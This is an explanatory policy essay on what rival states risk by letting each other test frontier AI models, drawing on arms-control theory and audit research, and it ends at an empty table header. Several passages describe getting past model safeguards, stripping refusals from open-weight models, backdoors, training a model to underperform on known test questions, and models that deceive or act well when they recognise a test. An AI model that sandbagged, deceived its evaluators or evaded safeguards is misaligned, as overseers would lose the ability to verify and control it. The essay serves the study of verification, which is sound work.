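# Security costs of letting a rival state test one's frontier AI models

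## What a rival's test would involve and what it could expose

States that compete in AI may still want to agree on limits for it, and each will want to know whether the other is keeping to them. The most direct check is to test each other's models. But testing a model requires access to it, and a rival could use that access to obtain the model itself, learn its design, or identify its weaknesses.

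Suppose two rival states agree that no AI model may give working help with a biological weapon, and each asks to test the other's best model. Their agreement sets a *red line*, an agreed limit on what a model may do or be able to do. *Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that has to show its compliance the Prover and the body that checks it the Verifier. In a reciprocal deal like this one, each state is both Prover and Verifier.

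*Frontier models* are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. A model's *architecture* is the design of its network, meaning its size, its layers and how they connect. Its *weights* are the numbers the network learned in training. Anyone who obtains the weights and the code to run them has the model without paying to train it.

### The steps of a test

Before testing begins, the two states have to turn the red line into something a tester can measure. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, treats turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers roughly the kind of rule needed. Under it, frontier models must undergo set tests of how much they would widen access to weapons of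 mass destruction, and if the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must deal with it and pass further tests before large-scale release. The paper also cautions that a state could verify beyond doubt that a model scores below a given threshold and still not know whether such a score means the model is safe.

The tested state then presents one of several versions of the model. A developer has snapshots from different points in training, a public version with filters on questions and answers, and often a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who can use only the public version and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model has the ability to help. If the red line concerns ability, the tester will want the helpful-only version with the filters off.

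The tester will also want to know that this is the best model the state has. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one or that no undeclared model exists elsewhere. So even an honest state with a compliant model will face requests for more questions, more time and deeper access, each of which adds to what the test may expose.

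The testers may query the model on the developer's servers from their own country, work in a supervised room on the developer's premises, or run a copy of the model on their own machines. The last option gives the rival state the weights before the test begins.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, which determine how far testers can see into a model. With *black-box access*, testers can question the model and see only its answers, sometimes with the written reasoning that precedes them. *Grey-box access* also lets them see some internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose. *White-box access* gives them access to everything, including the weights, although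 the weights can stay on the developer's servers while testers work on them remotely.

In the biological case, the testers would ask for the kinds of help a would-be weapon maker lacks. They would vary the wording, try known tricks for getting round refusals, and use whatever methods bring out the model's best performance, which is known as elicitation. This takes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, and judge that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses.

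Both sides will want a record of the test. The developer's servers can log everything the testers ask and do. This log protects the tested state against misuse, but it also gives that state a complete copy of the test.

The two states would also have to agree on who sees the results and who may publish them. They could share only a pass or fail result, or they could exchange full transcripts, which may themselves contain hazardous material or describe a gap in the safeguards. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its parent agency, NIST, released the findings with a statement from the Secretary of Commerce that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A state would be very unlikely to invite a rival to test its best model if the rival could publicize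 the results in this way.

### Why a check on behaviour needs the model itself

Some proposed agreements set limits that inspectors could check without querying any model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want Washington and Beijing to lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs. Frontier development occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, tap the network connections between them and read the power meters. Harack and colleagues judge computing power the easiest of the three inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing power) to place under verifiable controls, because it is a physical asset.

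Inspection of this kind also carries a security risk. In *Proving the Negative*, a comparison with nuclear arms control, Daley (2026) warns that records of chip use could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and how often a laboratory runs experiments. But the inspectors would not need to handle the model weights.

They could not learn how the model responds to a question about pathogens. Better training methods produce a more capable model with the same computing power. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when it is used, without a new training run that anyone could detect. A large training run is therefore only a warning sign. If the red line forbids working help with a biological weapon, someone has to ask the model for that help and examine its answer.

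### What the tested state may lose

The model's weights are the most valuable thing a rival could obtain. White-box access brings a tester closest to them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that seeing the model's internal signals makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model, potentially down to the weights themselves. After a leak, a developer can cancel an account or change a filter, but it cannot recall copied weights.

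A tester can also learn how the developer built the model. An expert can use the probabilities that grey-box access reveals to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. The tester may learn more from documents. A tester has good reason to ask how the developer filtered the training data, since filtering may have kept the model from learning certain material, but a full answer would describe methods that a competitor could copy.

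Plain answers also have some value, because a rival can train its own model on them, a practice known as *distillation*. But a test may add little to what a rival can already get. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes major Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

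A test would also show the rival what the model can do. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models that were about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of which used unpublished questions, placed it about eight months behind the frontier. A government that learns this about a rival has a better idea of how much time it has. Learning that the rival was ahead of its public claims would be at least as useful. Harack and colleagues mention a related case, in which an inspection would reveal that a state is bluffing about its power.

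A rival that tests a model thoroughly also learns how the model's safeguards fail. By fine-tuning the model or probing its filters, testers may find methods that get past them. The risk is greater if the model is in public use, because the rival could try those methods on the public version long after the test ends.

Finally, the test lets the rival use a powerful model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that joint testing may give the partner privileged access to both the models and the testing systems, and that a hostile partner could compromise either.

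Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain most of these risks with non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts, on-site escorts and logs of everything the testers do. They are writing about companies and the outside evaluators those companies admit. Escorts and logs would also help in a test by a rival state, but a non-disclosure agreement mostly would not, because an intelligence service has little reason to honour one and no court could force it to.

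### What the testing state may lose

A good test question reveals some of what its writer knows. To tell whether a model can give practical help with making a weapon or only repeat textbook knowledge, test writers must know which steps are hard and what a correct answer looks like, and governments classify some of that knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues single out tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities as an area where cooperation could leak national-security information.

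The choice of questions is informative even when no single question is secret. If a state reads two hundred of them and finds that half concern one kind of attack, it can guess what the tester fears most, or feels least able to defend against. Cyber tests could also reveal sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues observe that estimating what AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would want to share with a rival.

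The testers' methods are also valuable. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling language models to "think step by step" markedly improved their performance on many tasks, and that some developers then built the instruction into their products. A developer that watches skilled testers may learn how to get better performance from its own models. A precise measure of a dangerous ability can even help a state that wants to build a model with that ability.

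The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China share their approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, including the discovery of new pathogens. General procedures seem safe enough to share, but the test questions and elicitation techniques do not. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as a harder area for rivals to cooperate in than research on verification or common protocols. They advise keeping to less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content, which is not possible when testing for a red line on biological weapons.

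The testing state also reveals more with each round of tests. Once the tested state has a copy of the questions, it can train its next model to do badly on exactly those questions while keeping the underlying ability. The testing state then needs new questions, and has to expose more of what it knows to write them.

### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

The discussion so far has treated the two states as interchangeable, but the United States and China release their models differently. The leading American models are *closed*, meaning their developers keep the weights and sell access through their own servers. The developers of the best Chinese models mostly publish the weights for anyone to download, which the House Homeland Security Committee regards as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

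CAISI needed nobody's permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro because its weights were published. It ran them on cloud chips it chose. In November 2025, CAISI reported a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a tester runs the weights itself, the developer gets no log of the questions. A Chinese tester of a closed American model has to send every question to the developer's servers and, without an invitation, can test only the public version, with its safeguards in place.

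A deal to test each other's models would therefore be lopsided. The United States would give access to something it now keeps closed, and much of what it got in return would be things it can already download. But published weights do not disclose the training data or methods, and a red line that covers every model also covers those that Chinese developers have not released, which American testers would also need permission to test. The current situation could also change, since the committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

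Testers of an open-weight model also have to find out what it can do without its safeguards, because other people can remove them. The committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model, made by the company Zhipu, costs a few thousand dollars of computing. If anyone can remove the refusals that cheaply, a refusal during the test proves very little.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any state testing a rival's closed model by invitation. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the US-China talks that year had got as far as a proposed notification system for AI incidents.

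The nearest thing to an exception is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, while the model was still in effect closed. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. For the same comparison, they had tested the closed American models with the safeguards switched off. They did not state whether Moonshot had cooperated.

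## The theory of why rivals rarely agree to inspection

States seldom agree to limit weapons of any kind, so it is unsurprising that AI rivals don't invite each other to test their models. The reason states seldom agree is less obvious, because arming is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that two rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would give them and save the money.

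Coe and Vaynman think even honest states turn inspectors away because an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose something the rival could exploit. They call this the *transparency-security trade-off*. In their view, the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot be the whole story, because inspectors with enough access would catch any cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other to keep the deal.

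### The bargaining model

Two states bargain over the issues that divide them in repeated rounds. One, the inspected state, could arm in secret. The other, the inspector, begins each round by making an offer or by taking a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the inspector makes an offer, the inspected state chooses whether to allow monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms.

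An investment costs *k* and succeeds within the round with probability λ. Success becomes public immediately. Monitoring reveals a failed attempt with probability τ; otherwise it stays hidden. The inspecting state's spies and satellites already give it some chance of detection, and admitting inspectors raises that chance. In an AI agreement, arming would mean building a model that crosses the red line, and the other side's costly action would most likely be to speed up its own AI programme.

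Without a deal, the inspected state stays closed and arms. Under a deal it holds back, and the inspector rewards it with better offers. For this to last, secret arming must not pay. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency requirement*, and in slightly simplified notation it reads:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the total the two sides save by having a deal, which is also the most the inspector could offer as a reward. *G* is the value to the inspected state of arming successfully, compared with what it would get if punished. δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, weighted by the chance of being caught. The minimum, *m*, is the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality. It is higher for a state that could arm quickly or gain a lot by arming.

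The *security requirement* limits openness from above:

δW(τ) + E ≤ F

*W*(τ) is what the inspector could expect from a war or an arms race, given what it has learned from inspections, so it tends to rise with τ. *E* is what the inspected state could expect if it shut the inspectors out and armed. *F* is the total value the two states will share in later rounds. If *W*(τ) and *E* add up to more than *F*, no division of *F* can satisfy both states. The maximum, *M*, is the highest τ at which *W*(τ) + *E* does not exceed *F*.

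Suppose that the inspector's own intelligence falls short of *m*. Then a deal is possible if and only if

m ≤ M

Rivals can agree to inspection only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can allow without tempting the inspector to exploit what it sees.

The inspected state fears exposure because the inspector cannot make a binding promise not to use what it learns. A state may therefore refuse inspections even when it is keeping to the agreed limits. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps testers away from its helpful-only model might be hiding a breach of the limits, or it might only be protecting its methods.

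Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections gave the inspector no advantage, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The proof assumes that cooperation can raise τ as high as necessary. That is reasonable for a missile plant, which inspectors can watch around the clock, but doubtful for AI. Testers with full access to a model may still miss an ability it has, and they cannot test an undeclared model. So testing may be unable to reach *m*, even if it leaks nothing.

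The bargaining model also leaves out false alarms. AI testing could produce them, because two panels of experts could well disagree about whether a model's answer gives usable help with a weapon. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since the inspector might punish an honest state.

### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman checked the theory against the dispute over Iraq's weapons from 1990 to 2003, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, the sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites like these.

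Between the world wars, navies could count each other's battleships through spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. The great powers could therefore limit them without inspections. They reached no such agreement on aircraft and armies, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

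The Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They failed in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987, with the same two states and the same weapons. In between, negotiators devised less revealing inspections, but Soviet leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous. They concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. *M* therefore depends on how damaging leaders believe an inspection would be, and it can change with new leaders or better information.

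The arms races in which the trade-off appeared account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused, and other obstacles, such as domestic politics, were also present.

### A worked example with access levels

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The testing state's access to a frontier model is scored from 0 to 10. At 0 it has only the intelligence it gathers itself. At 2 it can question the public version, and at 4 the helpful-only version with the filters off. At 6 it can also fine-tune the model and see word probabilities. At 8 it can examine the internals and the training documents, and at 10 it has a copy of the weights.

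If two equally capable rivals each need at least level 4 access to be confident of catching a breach, and each can tolerate at most level 6, then levels 4, 5 and 6 would all support a deal. But developers might learn to train a model to hide an ability that testers can find only by examining the model's internals. If that raises the minimum to 7 while the maximum stays at 6, no level works, even though neither state has become more hostile.

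If one state is ahead, both numbers change for both states. The leader could cross the red line sooner and more reliably, so its rival needs to watch it more closely. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about states that are proficient in nuclear technology. The leader also has more to lose from exposure, since copying its methods would save the follower months of work. The leader's minimum might therefore rise to 5 and its maximum fall to 3. The follower's minimum might fall to 3. Its maximum might rise to 7, because the leader would find little worth copying, though it would still learn the model's weaknesses.

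| Case (illustrative numbers) | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the tested state can bear | Levels that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Equal rivals, abilities easier to hide | 7 | 6 | None |
| One-way lead, testing the follower | 3 | 7 | 3 to 7 |
| One-way lead, testing the leader | 5 | 3 | None |

The follower's wide range does not help, because a mutual deal is ruled out if the trade-off is too severe for just one of the states. Coe and Vaynman show this in an online appendix that extends their proof to two states that can both arm and both inspect. Daley adds that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to join.

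The treaty record gives this some support. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, between 54 and 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons, since each superpower had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks.

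The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranked fourth with a score of 49, even though the parties were far from equal in power, so strong powers can sometimes obtain deep inspection of a weaker one. If one state led in AI, the weaker state would also have to inspect the stronger one.

### Where a frontier model falls

A deal is easier to reach for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two variables. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspectors need to see. The second is *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. This affects what else inspectors would see during an inspection.

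Vaynman and Volpe categorised 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Warships have many uses but are easy to recognise, so states could limit them without inspectors. Military use of nuclear technology is harder to recognise from outside, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. But nuclear technology sits apart from the rest of the economy, so inspecting it reveals little about a country's army or its other industries. That helps explain why so many states have admitted nuclear inspectors.

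Distinguishability can also change. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets.

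Vaynman and Volpe call technologies that are both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated the "dead zone." This group includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since about 1970. States have reached almost no agreements on these technologies, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing verification system. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspecting those spacecraft might disclose too much.

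A frontier model does badly on both variables. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Integration is a bigger problem than it is for a satellite, because all of a model's abilities sit in the same weights. Inspectors can visit one dock at a shipyard and stay out of the next, but a model's knowledge of biology is not stored separately from the rest.

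Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. This is a forecast from the pattern across the 24 technologies they studied, which did not include AI. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, but a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

A red-line test avoids some of that drawback, since testers observe what the model does before anyone uses it to cause harm. It can also make the forbidden use easier to recognise, because an expert who reads working instructions for a pathogen knows what they are. This is less true of cyber abilities, because attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws. The test also does not reduce integration, since testers still handle a model that performs all its other tasks.

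### How the problems feed one another

So far we have treated *m* and *M* as fixed while the two states negotiate. Daley argues that efforts to solve one verification problem can make another worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival state use this doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

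Better technology does not reliably resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy. Software that gets better at spotting forbidden training runs in a state's records also gets better at extracting secrets from them, and the state has to consider what a rival might learn from those records years later.

This argument's account of domestic opponents draws on the history of nuclear test bans. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that states agree on verification when the key players want a deal and believe that workable checks will not be too burdensome. Players who do not want a deal try to block or limit cooperation by making it even harder to design checks that both sides can accept.

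Daley concludes that technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable standards, but politicians decide how much doubt "adequate" verification may leave. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow argued over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three. It was uncertain whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An opponent of an AI testing deal would find it easier to raise doubts, because there is always a prompt that the testers have not tried.

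The two sides may not even agree on what counts as spying. According to a Cold War study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while the Soviets thought inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage.

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. Evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets around it, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He builds on Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which lists demonstrable control over information among the factors that decide whether a new technology helps arms control. Engineers have proposed several ways to separate the evidence from the secrets, but Daley regards it as conjecture that any of them would hold up against a rival state.

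His example is the monitoring of computing power, and the cycle would probably move faster with tests of a model's behaviour. The compliance signal from a training run is one number, the total computing used, which by itself reveals little about how the model works. A behavioural test produces answers that are both the evidence and part of the secret. The states can agree to report only a pass or a fail, but someone or something still has to grade what the model wrote about the pathogen.

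Restrictions also weaken a behavioural test more than they weaken an inspection of a data centre's power use. An inspector who knows only how much power a data centre draws can still estimate the maximum computing done there, whereas a tester limited to the public version of a model learns almost nothing when it refuses a request. Each new round of test questions also shows the rival what the testing state knows and fears, while reading a power meter reveals little about the inspector. The testing state may therefore hold back as well, which would slow its demands for access but leave its doubts unresolved.

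States have sometimes reversed the cycle. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then proposed much narrower ones after realising that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. Reciprocity limits demands because each side must accept the same inspections it asks for. This limit is weaker when one side is well ahead, since the side that is behind risks less by asking for deep access.

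### Whether a deal would favour the readier cheat

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. Because China is behind in the best models and the chips that run them, they say, slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They add that under past treaties an unscrupulous party learned more about the regulated weapons than an honest one did. They would rather the United States deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

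The difference in law matters only if inspectors cannot detect cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, neither side has any goodwill, and a deal holds because each can see enough of what the other does. Dodge and Hochberg say that verifying that an adversary is obeying limits on AI is almost impossible, and most of their argument depends on this claim.

Their historical evidence supports the theory less well. They cite German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other powers knew of the breaches and did nothing. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain and France thought the inspections in Germany had worked, and that Britain became worried as the inspectors left. The treaty failed because nobody enforced it, and better inspection would not have fixed that.

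A deal that caps training runs would slow the leader, but a ban on models that help with biological weapons would delay it by little more than the time spent on tests. The strongest of the three objections is that the rival learns from inspection, which is why the leader in the worked example could tolerate only level 3.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant the assumption that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this would give rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished. The winner might also lose control of the system, or a handful of people might use it to take power at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds it.

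Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival is holding back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9, so verification could leave a great deal of doubt and still be enough to justify it.

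The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 1/2. At 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dodge and Hochberg in effect believe that this is the game. In that case, verification would have to make cheating visible early enough to punish, as Coe and Vaynman describe.

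A shared danger widens the bargaining range from both ends. It increases what the two sides save by making a deal, which lowers *m*, and it makes an arms race less attractive to the inspector, which raises *M*. In the worked example, the leader's minimum might fall from 5 to 4 and its maximum rise from 3 to 4, so a test could take place only at access level 4.

Katzke and Futerman accept Vaynman and Volpe's variables and conclude that arms control for ordinary AI is unlikely to succeed. They think it is more promising for a superintelligence project, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and because no economy would depend on the system before it existed. Neither advantage applies to a frontier model that companies already sell.

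Their point about how danger affects the temptation to cheat does carry over, but the effect differs from one red line to the next. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains much from a model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen, so *G* is small for that red line and a modest test might deter cheating. But both want models that can break into the other's networks, so a red line on cyber abilities would need deeper access to models that each state has more reason to hide.

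## How much access a useful test needs and how experts rate the risk

The worked example used invented access levels, and nobody has measured *m* or *M* for a real model. The nearest evidence is expert judgement. For *m*, researchers who study AI audits have described what testers can find at each depth of access. For *M*, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, rated what each kind of access could expose (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Most of these experts had companies and hired testers in mind, so their judgements need adjusting before they fit two rival states.

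### What testers can learn from answers alone

The claim that testers need more than a model's answers goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Its main argument is that one harmful answer proves the model can give harmful answers, but finding none after ten thousand prompts proves much less, because the tester chose those prompts from a practically endless set.

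*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which lets testers query a system and see its answers. It reasons that the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves, that testers do not need to understand its design, and that the developer runs less risk than with deeper access. The two positions are compatible, but an honest state that passes only a black-box test gives its rival little reason to trust it.

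### Matching the access to the test

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do something harmful, such as give working help with a pathogen. If the public version gives that help, black-box access is enough. If it refuses, the testers need the helpful-only version. If that version also fails, the testers may have prompted it badly. Charnock and colleagues think the model's raw reasoning can help testers tell whether the model really lacks the ability.

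Testers can miss rare answers. If a model names a crucial step correctly once in every thousand attempts, testers who ask a hundred times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If they know the right answer and it is short, they can instead use the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it is to give that answer.

Fine-tuning helps testers find abilities that a developer has tried to train away. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a few new training examples brought such abilities back. If the red line covers what a model could do after someone steals or modifies it, the testers need to fine-tune it themselves.

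Propensity tests look at what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users or hide its aims. Two states might want these tests for a red line against models that evade human control. Black-box testers can put the model in a tempting situation and watch what it does, but it may behave well only because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who can read the model's raw reasoning may be able to tell when this happens, although Casper and colleagues warn that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

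Testers who can read a model's internals have another source of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Testers could train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers, even on prompts nobody thought to try. A successful classifier shows that the model has the information, but the model may not be using it. These white-box methods are still imperfect. Researchers have used them to find harmful behaviour in open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside testers who had tried them on a closed one.

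Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals and filters hold up against someone determined to get past them. Black-box access can show failure here too. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025. The time they needed to find a general-purpose bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

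To judge whether safeguards will hold, testers need to study the filters separately from the model and see how the filters scored each prompt. The same access would help a hostile state learn how to break the public version. Two states could avoid this problem if they define the red line by what the helpful-only model (the version trained without refusals) can do. Safeguards would then be irrelevant as long as models stayed below the line. Once a model has the forbidden ability, compliance depends on its safeguards, so testers have to attack them.

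Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine black-, grey- and white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. These correspond roughly to levels 4, 6 and 8 in the worked example. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors and call it "clearly within reach" for developers. A rival checking compliance with a red line on biological weapons would probably need at least AL1, and AL2 if it suspected a hidden ability.

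Documents are a poor substitute for access to the model. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and Charnock and colleagues think black-box testers would struggle to find one even with the full training data. A developer that worries most about revealing its training methods can offer deeper access to the model and hand over fewer documents.

A treaty would have to list each item of access, because experts disagree about what counts as black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat it mostly as grey-box. If two states agreed only on "grey-box access", each could believe the other was breaking the deal.

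### How sure a rival would have to be

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They start with how confident an auditor wants to be, then determine how much access that requires.

| Assurance level | What the auditors get | What a developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months with several versions of one model, filters on or off | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
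| 2: moderate | Months of grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| 3: high | Years of white-box access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | All of the above, plus unannounced site visits, tests of the chips and several independent audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

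Brundage and colleagues put a level 1 audit at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the top two levels at several million dollars a year. A state could afford that, but the audits are technically and organisationally difficult. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 ready for use, and thought level 4 might be possible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Only level 4 offers "treaty-grade" confidence. At level 2, auditors still assume the company is not actively deceiving them, which a rival state cannot take for granted. Even level 3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat, at least when the stakes were very high.

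That is a stricter standard than the bargaining model requires. In Coe and Vaynman's account, inspectors need only a high enough chance of catching a cheat to make cheating not worth the risk, and that chance may be far below certainty. Brundage and colleagues also want to assess everything a company does, whereas a red line may concern a single ability. Two rivals could reasonably settle for less than level 4.

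But they could not make up the whole difference by testing one model more deeply, because much of what level 4 adds is a search for things the developer never declared, such as secret training runs or a second copy of the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit that accurately assesses one model can still be wrong about the company, because developers keep many versions and auditors may never see the riskiest one.

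They also think competing governments are unlikely to give each other access deep enough for meaningful verification. This is a cautious planning assumption. They acknowledge, though, that rivals have inspected each other's missile facilities.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted experts individually. In all, 39 experts contributed, including engineers, model testers and security specialists from AI companies, governments and civil society. They used Charnock and colleagues' three access levels and sorted the dangers into seven categories.

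*Model theft* means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. *Model manipulation* means altering the model, such as by planting a backdoor, while a *safety bypass* gets round its safeguards without altering it. *Accidental exposure* covers unintended leaks. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The remaining categories are *credential compromise*, in which someone steals a tester's login, and *access persistence*, in which access continues after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues treat *weaponisation*, the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome of the other risks.

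They then rated how much each type of access would enable each threat. "High" means the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. The ratings do not measure how much damage an attack would do. The main ratings follow, with a dash where the taskforce gave none.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure |
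|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
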